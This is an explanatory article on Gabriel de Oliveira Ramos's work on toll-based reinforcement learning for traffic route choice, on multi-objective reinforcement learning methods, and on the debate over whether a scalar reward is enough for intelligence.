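# Gabriel de Oliveira Ramos on multi-objective reinforcement learning and the limits of scalar reward

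## Who is Gabriel de Oliveira Ramos, and what did his traffic research show?

Gabriel de Oliveira Ramos is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is usually a scalar, meaning one number per step. Many practical problems have several conflicting objectives, such as speed and cost, and researchers disagree about whether one number can represent them all. Ramos co-wrote two 2022 papers on the subject: a practical guide to reinforcement learning with several objectives, and "Scalar reward is not enough", a reply to David Silver and three colleagues, who had argued that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence. Before that, he led research on how drivers learn which routes to take to work.

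### Career

Ramos completed his doctorate in 2018 at the Universidade Federal do Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Porto Alegre, Brazil, advised by Ana Bazzan and co-advised by Bruno da Silva. His thesis passed with distinction, which fewer than one in five theses at its institute received that year, according to a summary by Ramos, Bazzan and da Silva, *Regret Minimisation and System-Efficiency in Route Choice*. From April to November 2018 he belonged to an artificial intelligence research group in Belgium, according to the researchportal.be page *Gabriel De Oliveira Ramos*. *Learning System-Efficient Equilibria in Route Choice Using Tolls*, a 2018 workshop paper by Ramos, da Silva and colleagues, gives his address as the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. He then moved to the Universidade do Vale do Rio dos Sinos (Unisinos) in São Leopoldo, which was still his affiliation in *RouteChoiceEnv* (Thomasini,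 Alegre and colleagues, 2023).

He is the fourth of twelve authors on the reply to Silver and the fifteenth of eighteen on the guide, so neither paper reflects his views alone. Portuguese web and news searches turned up no statement by him on AI safety. dblp's *Gabriel de Oliveira Ramos*, which lists publications up to January 2026, includes only one paper under his name alone, a 2017 outline of his thesis.

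### How a commuter learns a route

A commuter drives to work every day and has a few routes to choose from. In reinforcement learning, the commuter is an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions and learns from the results, and each route is an action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here the situation is the same every morning, so a policy is just a choice of route. The scalar reward is minus the travel time in minutes, so a 60-minute trip earns −60 and a shorter trip earns more.

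Three route-choice algorithms that Ramos and his co-authors published between 2017 and 2020 build on Q-learning, a standard method from around 1990. The commuter keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward to expect from each route a. After driving route a and receiving the reward r(a), the commuter revises the estimate for that route and leaves the others alone:

Q(a) ← (1 − α) · Q(a) + α · r(a)

The learning rate α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how far the latest trip shifts the estimate. If α is 0.2, the current estimate is −60 and today's trip took 80 minutes, the new estimate is 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × (−80) = −64. A trip 20 minutes longer than estimated therefore shifts the estimate by four minutes.

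A commuter who always took the route with the best estimate might never find out that another had become faster. Ramos's drivers therefore explore by picking a route at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise take the one that looks best. Both α and ε shrink as the days pass, so the drivers' route choices become more stable.

Q-learning finds the best policy for a single learner in a stable environment, provided that the learner keeps trying every action. In traffic, each driver's environment is unstable because the time a route takes depends on how many other drivers choose it, and they are all learning too. The best route therefore keeps changing. No general guarantee covers many agents learning at once. Ramos looked for guarantees in this one problem, where the structure of road traffic helps.

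### Why selfish drivers lose time

In a made-up example, 100 drivers choose between two roads every morning. Road A always takes 100 minutes. Road B takes x minutes when x drivers use it.

Road B is never slower than road A, so drivers switch to B until practically all of them are on it, and the average trip takes about 100 minutes. No driver can then save time by switching alone. Traffic engineers call this the user equilibrium, which is the same idea as a Nash equilibrium in game theory. If 50 drivers took each road instead, those on A would need 100 minutes and those on B only 50, for an average of 75. This split is the system optimum, the one with the lowest average travel time. Drivers wouldn't keep to it on their own, because anyone on road A could switch to B and arrive after 51 minutes.

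The waste comes from a cost that drivers ignore. A driver who joins road B adds one minute to the trip of everybody already on it. A marginal-cost toll, an idea that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, charges each driver for the delay imposed on the others. Its formula is

m = x · f′(x)

where f(x) is the travel time with x drivers on the road and f′(x) is the extra time that one more driver adds. On road B f′(x) is 1, so with 50 drivers the toll is worth 50 minutes. Time and toll together then cost 100, the same as road A, and nobody has a reason to move. The user equilibrium under the toll coincides with the system optimum.

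The drivers have gained nothing so far. Each still bears a total cost of 100, now partly in money, and the saving has gone to whoever collects the toll.

### Learning from regret

The earliest of the three Q-learning algorithms, which did not involve tolls, dealt with whether drivers who know only their own trips reach the user equilibrium at all. In *Learning to Minimise Regret in Route Choice*, Ramos, da Silva and Bazzan (2017) had drivers learn from regret, the gap between the average reward a driver has earned and the average it would have earned by always taking the single best action.

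Computing that gap requires the travel times of routes the driver did not take. For each of these routes, the algorithm, regret-minimising Q-learning, uses the time the driver last experienced on it, or the empty-road time if the driver has never tried it. The algorithm averages these records to score each route, and a route's estimated regret is how far its score falls below the best one.

Suppose a driver in the two-road example takes B in 80 minutes, then A in 100, then B in 60. The record for B is 80, 80 and 60, with the middle figure carried over from the first day, and averages about 73. The record for A is 100 on all three days. Road A therefore has an estimated regret of about 27 minutes, and road B has none. The driver updates Q with this regret instead of the travel time and comes to favour the road with lower regret.

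Ramos and colleagues argue that average regret shrinks towards zero and that the drivers converge to an approximate user equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by switching routes. They tested the method with 4,200 simulated drivers on three networks derived from Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows everyone down. Average travel times came within 0.5% of the user equilibrium, while those under ordinary Q-learning were off by 7 to 8%.

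The proof is weaker than the test results. It relies on every driver trying every route infinitely often, but the probability of exploring on day t is μ^t, for a constant μ below 1, and those probabilities add up to a finite total. With μ at 0.99, a value used in the tests, a driver can expect about 99 exploratory trips over an unlimited number of days. That may well be enough to find a good route among three, but the proof requires infinitely many. The two toll algorithms that followed use the same schedule. The claims of convergence "in the limit" therefore depend on the simulations more than the theorems suggest.

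### Charging drivers after the trip

Reaching the user equilibrium has limited benefit for the public, since everyone in the two-road example then travels for 100 minutes. In *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*, Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2020) added the marginal-cost toll to the reward. Their toll-based Q-learning is ordinary Q-learning except that the reward is minus the sum of travel time and toll.

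Their main practical idea concerns who works out the toll. The formula x · f′(x) seems to call for an authority that counts the cars on every road. Ramos and colleagues avoid this by assuming that travel time has the form

f(x) = F + p · x^β

where F is the time on an empty road and p and β are constants of the road. The marginal-cost toll is then β · p · x^β, which equals β · (f − F). A navigation device in the car needs only the constant β, the empty-road time and the time the trip took. If β is 4 and a road that takes 10 minutes when empty took 12 today, the toll is worth 8 minutes.

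The device charges the driver at the end of the trip, when the delay is known. Other schemes announce tolls beforehand based on past traffic, and Ramos and colleagues use a ten-driver version of the two-road example to show how inaccurate these tolls can be. Road B carries six drivers on the first day, ten on the second and five on the third. Tolls copied from the day before would be 0, 6 and 10, so on the third day drivers would pay double the cost they impose. Because the device charges after the trip, drivers don't know the toll when they choose a route and have to learn it from experience, as they learn the travel times.

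In simulations on 15 road networks, the drivers came within 0.2% of the system optimum on average, while toll-free Q-learners ended about 9.3% away from it. Ramos and colleagues report this difference as a 9.1% fall in congestion.

Most of that gain comes from small artificial networks. On one of them, drivers without tolls took a third longer than the optimum, and the toll removed all of the excess. On the three networks modelled on real places (Anaheim, Sioux Falls and eastern Massachusetts), the improvement was only between 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points, because drivers there were already within 4% of the optimum without tolls. Ramos and colleagues expected larger benefits in practice, citing a 2008 estimate that poor coordination adds about 30% to drivers' travel time. Their simulations of real places show little sign of a gap that large.

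The toll did about as well as difference rewards, a rival technique that rewards each agent according to how much its presence changes the result for everyone. Difference rewards came within 0.3% of the optimum, and the two methods' averages do not differ significantly at the 5% level. The better argument for the toll is that, unlike difference rewards, it can be computed without a central authority that can see all the traffic.

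### Drivers who value time and money differently

Toll-based Q-learning treats a minute and a minute's worth of toll as equal for everybody. Real drivers differ, and Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, gave each driver a weight h between 0 and 1 for money as against time. The cost that a driver perceives is

(1 − h) · f + h · toll

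A driver with h near 1 cares mostly about money, and one with h near 0 mostly about time.

Ordinary marginal-cost tolls fail with such drivers. Suppose all 100 drivers in the two-road example have h = 0.25. Road A has no toll, so its weighted cost is 0.75 × 100 = 75. Road B's weighted cost is 0.75x + 0.25x = x. The two are equal when 75 cars take road B, so the drivers settle there. The average trip then takes 81 minutes instead of the optimal 75, because the toll is too small to keep people in a hurry off the fast road.

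Generalised toll-based Q-learning corrects for this by tailoring the toll to the driver. If m is the marginal-cost toll, the new charge is

toll = (m + f · h) / h

Putting this into the perceived cost gives (1 − h) · f + m + f · h. The terms with h cancel, leaving f + m whatever the driver's weight. At the optimum on road B, f and m are both 50. A driver with h = 0.5 pays a toll of 150 and perceives a cost of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 150 = 100. A driver with h = 0.25 pays a toll of 250 and perceives a cost of 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 250, which is also 100. Road A now needs a toll too. Its marginal-cost toll is zero, but the formula charges everyone 100 there. Without that charge, these two drivers would perceive road A as costing 50 and 75 and would switch to it from road B.

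These tolls are large, and they rise quickly for drivers who care little about money. At h = 0.05, the toll on road B is 1,050. Ramos and colleagues therefore let the authority refund a chosen share of the revenue, split equally among drivers with the same origin and destination. The refund should not affect which route a driver chooses, because it is the same for every route. The model weights the toll by h but counts the refund at full value, which is awkward if both are money. Ramos and colleagues suggest that refunds might take some other form.

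A toll that depends on h also gives drivers a reason to lie about h, because the charge falls as the reported weight rises. A driver with h = 0.25 who reports 0.5 pays 150 on road B instead of 250, and perceives a cost of 75 rather than 100. To deter this, the system counts, every 100 days, the trips on which a driver did not take the cheapest route for someone with the reported weight. It allows for some mismatches, since drivers may simply be exploring other routes. A driver with too many pays a penalty equal to the marginal-cost tolls on all the trips in that period. On road B this comes to 50 a trip, twice the perceived cost saved by lying.

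The penalty is big enough, but the accompanying theorem compares honest drivers only with liars who get caught. A lone liar in the two-road example could escape detection. At the optimum, both roads cost 100 to a driver who really has h = 0.5, so someone who falsely reports 0.5 and takes road B every day looks consistent. If many drivers lied, road B would fill up and no longer be the lowest-cost choice for the weight they reported, which would expose them. The penalties did work in the simulations. With preferences spread uniformly and no refunds, unpunished lying raised average travel time from 1.005 to 1.009 times the optimum, and the penalties brought it back to 1.005.

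Ramos and colleagues ran the main tests on simulated networks with between 1,700 and 360,600 drivers. Each run lasted 10,000 simulated days, and they repeated it 30 times. They compared the new algorithm with toll-based Q-learning and with a 2017 tolling scheme by Guni Sharon and colleagues. The figures below give average travel time as a multiple of the system optimum, for uniformly spread preferences and no refunds.

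| Network | Drivers | Generalised toll-based Q-learning | Toll-based Q-learning | Sharon and colleagues' scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim | 104,694 | 1.007 | 1.008 | 1.008 |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 65,576 | 1.015 | 1.023 | 1.023 |
| Sioux Falls | 360,600 | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.010 |
| Average, all networks | | 1.002 | 1.020 | 1.020 |

The average excess over the optimum falls from 2% to 0.2%. As with the earlier toll, the advantage is smaller on the networks modelled on real places, and it depends on how much drivers differ. When drivers' weights cluster closely around 0.5, the competing algorithms average 1.003 and 1.004, leaving little room for improvement. Refunds also worsen the results slightly. On Sioux Falls, with half the revenue returned, the new algorithm reached 1.010 and plain toll-based Q-learning 1.009.

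### Limits of the traffic model

These results all come from simple simulations. Traffic is static, meaning the program adds up how many drivers chose each road and computes all the travel times at once, with no queues, accidents or rush hour. The time on a road depends only on the number of cars on it, through a formula with a single power of that number. Drivers choose from at most sixteen routes, and all of them run the same learning algorithm. They need 10,000 daily trips to learn, which would take a commuter more than 27 years. Ramos and colleagues name slow convergence as a main weakness, and they note that nobody had studied how people would respond to such tolls.

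The assumption that matters most for the later debate is that the reward weights time and money linearly. Drivers in the last algorithm care about both, but each learns from a scalar reward that adds time multiplied by 1 − h to money multiplied by h. The toll formula depends on this weighting because it cancels h only if h fully describes how a driver trades minutes for money. No single h can describe a commuter who will pay almost anything to arrive by nine but nothing to arrive even earlier, or one who pays tolls without hesitation until the month's budget runs out.

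## How does an agent learn when it has several objectives?

In many problems, unlike in Ramos's toll model, the rate at which a user would trade one objective for another is unknown, changes over time or depends on how much of each the user already has. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021), which Ramos co-wrote and a journal published in 2022, explains how to build agents for such cases. The agent in the guide receives a vector reward, a list of numbers with one for each objective. The user's preferences go into a separate utility function, which turns results on several objectives into one number that measures how good they are for the user.

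### Five complaints about hand-tuned rewards

An engineer who trains an agent to run a dam usually starts by guessing the rewards: some points for each unit of electricity, a deduction when farmers go short of water, and a large penalty for a flood. If the agent behaves badly, the engineer changes the numbers and retrains it until its behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues make five criticisms of this approach.

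The search is semi-blind because the engineer sees only the policies that a few guesses produce, and an acceptable policy may be far from the best one. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, in which a piston presses oil-bathed plates together to transmit power. The clutch should engage quickly and smoothly. A 2012 study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. A 2013 study tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies outperformed the earlier ones. This supports searching more widely, though an equally thorough search over scalar rewards might have found the same policies.

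Hand-tuning the reward also gives engineers choices that belong to others. A government and the people who live by the lake should decide how much flood risk to accept in return for irrigation. Instead, the engineer has to decide before anyone has seen which trade-offs are possible. The engineer also can't easily predict the effect of changing the reward, since doubling the reward for electricity need not double the amount produced.

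A scalar reward also makes decisions hard to explain afterwards. Suppose a robot destroys a vase and its owner wants to know why it didn't swerve. With a scalar reward, the only available answer is that swerving would have lowered the expected value by, say, 3.451. With separate objectives, the answer might be that swerving would have cut the risk to the vase to almost nothing but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then check whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or the utility function gave too much weight to a harmless bump.

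The last two complaints are that a sum of rewards may not be able to express some preferences, such as a wish to treat several people fairly, and that an agent needs retraining whenever its user's preferences change.

Only the complaint about fit concerns what a scalar reward can express. Better practice could ease some of the others. For example, an engineer could train the robot on a weighted sum and still record the risks to the vase and the dog separately.

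### Vector rewards and the Pareto front

The formal model in the guide is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, the probability μ(s) of starting in each state, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function **R**. It differs from the ordinary model only in that **R** returns a vector of d numbers, where d is the number of objectives. A policy π then has a value vector, the discounted sum of the rewards it earns on average:

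**V**^π = E[**r**₁ + γ·**r**₂ + γ²·**r**₃ + …]

In a made-up example, a reservoir operator divides each day's water between an east town and a west town. Policy A sends it all east and yields (10, 0). Policy C sends it all west and yields (0, 10). Policy B serves both towns but loses some water to leaks, and yields (4, 4).

Policy π Pareto-dominates policy π′ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

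V_i^π ≥ V_i^π′ for every i, and V_i^π > V_i^π′ for some i

The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates:

PF = {π : there is no π′ with **V**^π′ ≻ **V**^π}

where ≻ stands for "dominates". A, B and C are all on the front, since moving from any one of them to another leaves one town worse off.

Choosing among them takes a utility function u. The simplest kind is linear weighting, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results:

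u(**V**) = w₁·V₁ + w₂·V₂ + … + w_d·V_d

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and no linear weighting will lead the agent to learn B. If the east town has weight w, A scores 10w and C scores 10(1 − w), so one of them always scores at least 5, while B scores 4. Yet B is the best of the three for an operator who wants the worse-served town to get as much as possible. That operator's utility is the smaller of the two towns' numbers, which is 4 for B and 0 for A and C.

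If nobody knows u in advance, the agent can learn a coverage set, a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function the user might have. In symbols, for each such u the set contains a policy π with

u(**V**^π) ≥ u(**V**^π′) for every policy π′

The coverage set is A, B and C if the operator's utility could be any function that never falls when a town gets more water. If the utility is certain to be linear, A and C are enough and form a convex coverage set.

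### Average results or single runs

The operator could also toss a coin every morning between A and C. Whether this is a good idea depends on when the utility function applies. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), the operator averages the results over many runs first and then applies the utility function. Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), the operator applies the utility function to each run's result first and then averages:

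SER: u(E[Σ γ^t · **r**_t])

ESR: E[u(Σ γ^t · **r**_t)]

Here each day is a run. If utility is the smaller of the two towns' amounts, the coin toss scores 5 under SER, because the towns get (5, 5) on average, and it beats B. Under ESR it scores 0, because each day one town gets no water, and B does better, with 4.

SER suits towns with large storage tanks, which can rely on their average supply, while ESR suits towns that must use their water the day it arrives. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so SER is appropriate. If the employer fines every late arrival, each trip has to be on time, so ESR is appropriate. ESR also applies to a patient who can choose a treatment only once. Under linear weighting, the two criteria lead to the same policies, so people who use scalar rewards rarely encounter the distinction.

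With a scalar reward, some non-random policy is always among the best, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring random ones, but with several objectives and SER, a random policy can be strictly better. The coin toss even Pareto-dominates B, so B is no longer on the Pareto front once the operator allows random policies. Tossing a biased coin between A and C can give any average on the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), so an agent that has learned only those two policies can produce all the best trade-offs by mixing them.

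Random policies aren't always acceptable. Patients would object to a doctor who chose their medicine at random, and people downstream wouldn't want a dam policy with a small chance of emptying the reservoir.

### From preferences to a policy

Hayes and colleagues recommend a procedure of five steps:

1. Collect whatever is known about the user's utility, including whether it depends on averages or on single runs. If the objectives are goods for sale on an open market, for example, prices make the utility linear.
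2. Decide which types of policy are allowed, such as random ones.
3. Work out from this which set of policies the agent has to learn.
4. Choose or design an algorithm that can learn that set.
5. If the set has more than one policy, design a way for the user to select one.

The table applies the third step to the two towns, for a user whose exact utility function is unknown and who cares about averages.

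| Possible utility functions | Random policies allowed? | What to learn | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes or no | Convex coverage set | A and C |
| Any that never falls as an objective improves | No | Pareto coverage set | A, B and C |
| Any that never falls as an objective improves | Yes | Convex coverage set, for mixing | A and C |

The guide has no equivalent table for ESR. Hayes and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for ESR, and that reinforcement learning researchers had studied the criterion very little.

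### Learning one policy

If the utility function is known and unlikely to change, the agent needs only one policy. The simplest single-policy algorithms extend Q-learning, the method Ramos's drivers used. For each state and action, the agent stores a list of estimates, one per objective. It applies the utility function to each action's list and takes the action with the highest result, except when it occasionally explores. It then receives a vector reward and updates each estimate in that action's list by the usual Q-learning rule.

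In a task with several steps, that rule relies on the Bellman equation, according to which the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The agent can therefore ignore the past, since rewards already received add the same amount to every option. Linear weighting preserves this property. Non-linear utility functions generally don't:

u(past + future) ≠ u(past) + u(future)

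Suppose the reservoir operator now decides twice a day, and each half-day offers (5, 0), (0, 5) or (2, 2). Utility is still the smaller of the day's two totals. On their own, the afternoon options are worth 0, 0 and 2, so an agent that ignores the past splits the water. But if the morning's water went east, splitting gives a total of (7, 2), worth 2, while sending the afternoon's water west gives (5, 5), worth 5. If the morning's water went west, the best choice is east. The water level is the same in both cases, so the agent can't choose correctly from the level alone.

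Adding the rewards received so far to the state fixes this problem. The agent then treats "afternoon, after (5, 0)" and "afternoon, after (0, 5)" as different situations and can learn a different action for each. Utility also becomes additive again, because the gains at each step, u(past + **r**) − u(past), sum to the utility of the whole day. Here the gain is 0 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon.

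This makes learning slower, because every possible running total becomes a separate situation. The agent must also keep track of its rewards after deployment, not just during training, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out. Even with the running total, these algorithms may miss the best policy under SER in environments with an element of chance, because the right action in one state depends on what the agent would do and earn in states it doesn't reach in the current run.

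Other algorithms avoid the Bellman equation. Expected Utility Policy Gradient, which Diederik Roijers and colleagues published in 2018 for ESR, applies the utility function to the total rewards of complete runs and adjusts the policy directly.

### Learning many policies

When the utility function is unknown or may change, Hayes and colleagues recommend multi-policy learning. The agent learns a coverage set in advance, so the user can choose a policy, or change it later, without retraining. They demonstrate this on a simulated dam with two objectives, avoiding floods and meeting water demand.

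Their algorithm is multi-objective natural evolution strategies (MONES). The policy is a small neural network that reads the water level and sets how much to release. Each connection in the network has a bell curve in place of a fixed strength, so drawing one value from every curve produces a complete policy. MONES then repeats three steps:

1. Draw 50 policies and run each of them ten times on the simulated dam.
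2. Score each policy by its average results. Policies that no other policy dominates get rank 0, those that are undominated once the first group is removed get −1, and so on. A bonus of up to 1 rewards policies whose results differ from their neighbours'.
3. Shift the bell curves so that high-scoring policies become more likely.

After 30 rounds, 48 of the 50 policies were on or reasonably close to the best trade-offs found, and they were well spread out. For comparison, Hayes and colleagues ran a single-objective version of the algorithm 30 times, each time with a different random linear weighting. Most of those runs ended at nearly the same trade-off, with few floods and much unmet demand. At the same settings, the 30 runs took a total of 450,000 simulations, compared with 15,000 for MONES.

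That comparison favors MONES, since the single-objective algorithm started from scratch each time and drew its weights without regard to earlier results. The guide also describes better ways to learn a coverage set through a series of single-objective problems. One of them, Optimistic Linear Support, chooses each new weighting based on the policies found so far. In the two-town example, it would first give all the weight to the east town and find A, then give it all to the west town and find C. With equal weights, A and C both score 5. The algorithm would check that weighting, find nothing better and stop after three searches without finding B.

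### Ramos's work on shortest paths

Ramos has used Optimistic Linear Support to plan routes. dblp lists three papers on the subject between 2022 and 2025, all with Juarez da Silva and Jorge Barbosa. The papers deal with networks where each link has separate values for objectives such as time, money and risk, and where links and junctions can appear or vanish without warning, as when an accident closes a road. Recalculating every route after each change is wasteful because most routes are unaffected. The first algorithm, from 2022, updated only the affected routes from a single starting point. It took longer than an existing method to compute the initial routes but updated them faster.

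*An efficient all-pairs approach for multi-objective dynamic shortest path problems* (da Silva, Ramos and Barbosa, 2025) extends this to routes between every pair of points. It combines Optimistic Linear Support with a method that corrects route costs step by step as the network changes. In the paper's tests, the combined method produced Pareto-optimal routes more than 3.22 times as fast as the baseline algorithms.

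This is planning rather than reinforcement learning, because the algorithm already knows the cost of each link. The reliance on linear weights also matters more here than for the reservoir, because a traveller making a single trip can't average two extreme routes. A compromise route like B might therefore be the best choice, and a search over linear weights alone would miss it.

### Utility functions for a single objective

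*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), which Ramos also co-authored, applies the same ideas to tasks with only one reward. Its main example is a mining company that can carry on as usual or commit most of its workforce to risky exploration, which might produce far more ore. The company pays a penalty if it delivers less than its contracts require. Breaking a contract would also damage its reputation, but nobody can say by how much.

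Vamplew and colleagues make the reward simply the amount of ore mined, and put everything else into the utility function:

u_h = d · (total ore) − c · (p + h)

Here d is the price of a unit of ore, p is the penalty, c is 1 if the company breaks the contract and 0 if it doesn't, and h is the unknown harm to the company's reputation. The agent learns a policy for each of many values of h, and the managers choose among these policies.

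Suppose, with invented figures, that ore sells at 1 a unit, the contract requires 50 units and the penalty is 20. Normal work always yields 60 units. Exploration yields 140 or 20 with equal probability. Normal work is then worth 60, and exploration is worth

½ · 140 + ½ · (20 − 20 − h) = 70 − h/2

Exploration is better if h is below 20, so the managers no longer need an exact figure for their reputation. They only have to decide whether it is worth more or less than 20.

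Vamplew and colleagues propose treating the discount factor and the agent's tolerance for risk the same way, as settings that users choose after seeing the results. They write that conventional single-objective reinforcement learning can't learn multiple policies like this. This is true of a single training run with a fixed reward, but an engineer could give u_h as a scalar reward at the end of the contract and train a separate agent for each h. The utility-based method is mainly more efficient, because one neural network can take h as an input and use experience gained under one value to improve the policies for the others.

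### What it costs

A Pareto front can contain infinitely many policies, and the number needed for even a modest approximation grows quickly with the number of objectives. Varying linear weights in steps of 0.1 gives 11 combinations for two objectives, 286 for four and about 3.3 million for sixteen. Real problems can be that large: Hayes and colleagues cite an analysis of tank purchases with about seventeen objectives. But most algorithms handle two to four, according to Park and Sung's *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

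Park and Sung compress a long reward vector into a shorter one while the agent learns. Each new number is a positively weighted sum of the original ones, possibly plus a constant, which guarantees that the best policies for the short vector are also Pareto-optimal for the long one. Their method outperformed other ways of compressing rewards during training, including in a task with sixteen objectives. However, users can adjust only the compressed objectives, so they cannot choose some trade-offs among the original ones.

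*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tests, gives a more hopeful result. Performance stayed fairly stable as the number of objectives quadrupled, provided the objectives were simple and the network was large and well trained. But the benchmark measured performance by the share of available resources the agent used, because finding the true Pareto front required too much computation. An agent could score well while ignoring what the user wanted the resources for.

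Controlling robots with continuous movements is difficult even with few objectives. Exact methods are computationally intractable for high-dimensional problems, according to *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025), and weighted sums take little computation but hide conflicts between objectives. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) reports better approximations of the Pareto front than the previous best algorithm on several robot control tasks, but still describes good approximations as a challenge. Learned policies also showed limited ability to generalise when *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested leading algorithms across varied versions of the same environments. In November 2026, policies that could handle different tasks as well as different preferences were still a research goal, which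 *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pursues.

Even with a perfect coverage set, the user still has to choose a policy. A person can compare a handful of policies, but not thousands. Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) addressed this in a traffic-control problem with 11 objectives by asking users which of two solutions they preferred and using the answers to model their utility. People can often make such comparisons when they consider one objective at a time, but Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that ranking all the possible behaviours is much harder. The figures users see are the agent's own estimates and may be wrong, so Hayes and colleagues advise testing every policy separately before anyone chooses. Park and Sung observe that researchers have studied how to elicit preferences far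 less than they have studied learning algorithms, and usually assume that the user will supply the weights.

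## Can a single reward number account for intelligence?

Multi-objective methods can be useful even if a scalar reward is enough for intelligence. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward is enough* that it is. Their reward-is-enough hypothesis is that we can understand intelligence and its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. Ramos and eleven co-authors replied a year later that a single number cannot account for intelligence.

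### The case for one number

Suppose a squirrel's only reward is being less hungry. To earn much of this reward, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. Nobody needs to reward perception, planning, memory or social skill separately, because a squirrel without them goes hungry. Silver and colleagues think many other rewards, such as avoiding pain, would demand much the same abilities, so the exact choice of reward may not matter. Even an agent that earns a point for each round pebble might need tools, vehicles and help from people.

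Silver and colleagues hypothesise that abilities arise without anyone rewarding them directly, provided the environment is rich enough. This is a stronger claim than that a suitable reward exists for any behaviour, since an engineer can always reward correct sentences to get correct sentences. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that received a reward only at the end of a game of Go, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned them together, and the same method worked for chess and shogi. But a board game has one clear objective, so AlphaZero's success is little evidence that a single reward can handle conflicting objectives.

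Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They treat learning with several objectives as a special case. They argue that a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases, but a solution to a special case usually doesn't generalise.

### What the reply concedes

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and for agents to develop and use language. They also accept that an agent with a scalar reward might develop several internal rewards of its own. They think designing such rewards directly is more practical, but acknowledge that practicality is not an argument against a theoretical hypothesis.

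"Scalar reward is not enough" disagrees with Silver and colleagues about perception, social intelligence, generalisation and the subtler uses of language, mostly because these involve trade-offs. An animal that turns its head to look for predators spends time and energy. A speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. Trade-offs alone don't require a vector reward, though. Silver and colleagues also use the head-turning example, and say a reward maximiser would take the time and energy into account. A speaker who loses someone's trust also loses future reward.

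Vamplew and colleagues add that games in which players receive vector payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium. This distinguishes them from ordinary games but doesn't show that socially intelligent players need vector payoffs. The reply therefore depends largely on its general arguments about what a scalar reward can't do.

### Rewards without memory

Some apparent limits of scalar rewards come from a separate restriction. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Doina Precup and Satinder Singh co-wrote both that paper and "Reward is enough".

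One of these tasks is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A smaller task shows the difficulty. An agent passes through two rooms and must press a different button, 1 or 2, in each. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for the buttons in the first room, and b₁ and b₂ those in the second. Then

(a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁) = (a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂)

The left side adds up what the two acceptable policies earn and the right side what the two unacceptable ones earn, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no matching reward.

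The problem disappears if the state records which button the agent pressed first, since the agent can then earn a point for pressing the other one. Silver and colleagues' definitions permit this, because their agent acts on its whole history and the environment that issues the reward can also depend on history. The theorem assumes a finite environment and a reward that doesn't depend on the past, so it limits standard practice more than the hypothesis.

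Attitudes to risk raise the same issue. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked whether a new reward could make an agent cautious if its total were a curved function of the old total, so that each extra point counted for less. They proved that no Markov reward can do this for every conceivable sequence of states and actions when the discount factor is at least 0.5. For Markov rewards, this contradicts Silver and colleagues' remark about risk.

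In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1 for its second reward. If it strongly dislikes variation in its total, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do so only if the state records the first reward.

Bowling and colleagues also worked out exactly when a scalar reward is enough to express a goal. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and begin with four classic axioms:

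- Completeness: any two options are comparable.
- Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
- Independence: if one option is better than another, it remains better when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportion.
- Continuity: for any three options ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

If all four hold, a utility function u exists for histories, and the reward for a step can be the utility it adds:

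r = u(history with the new step) − u(history so far)

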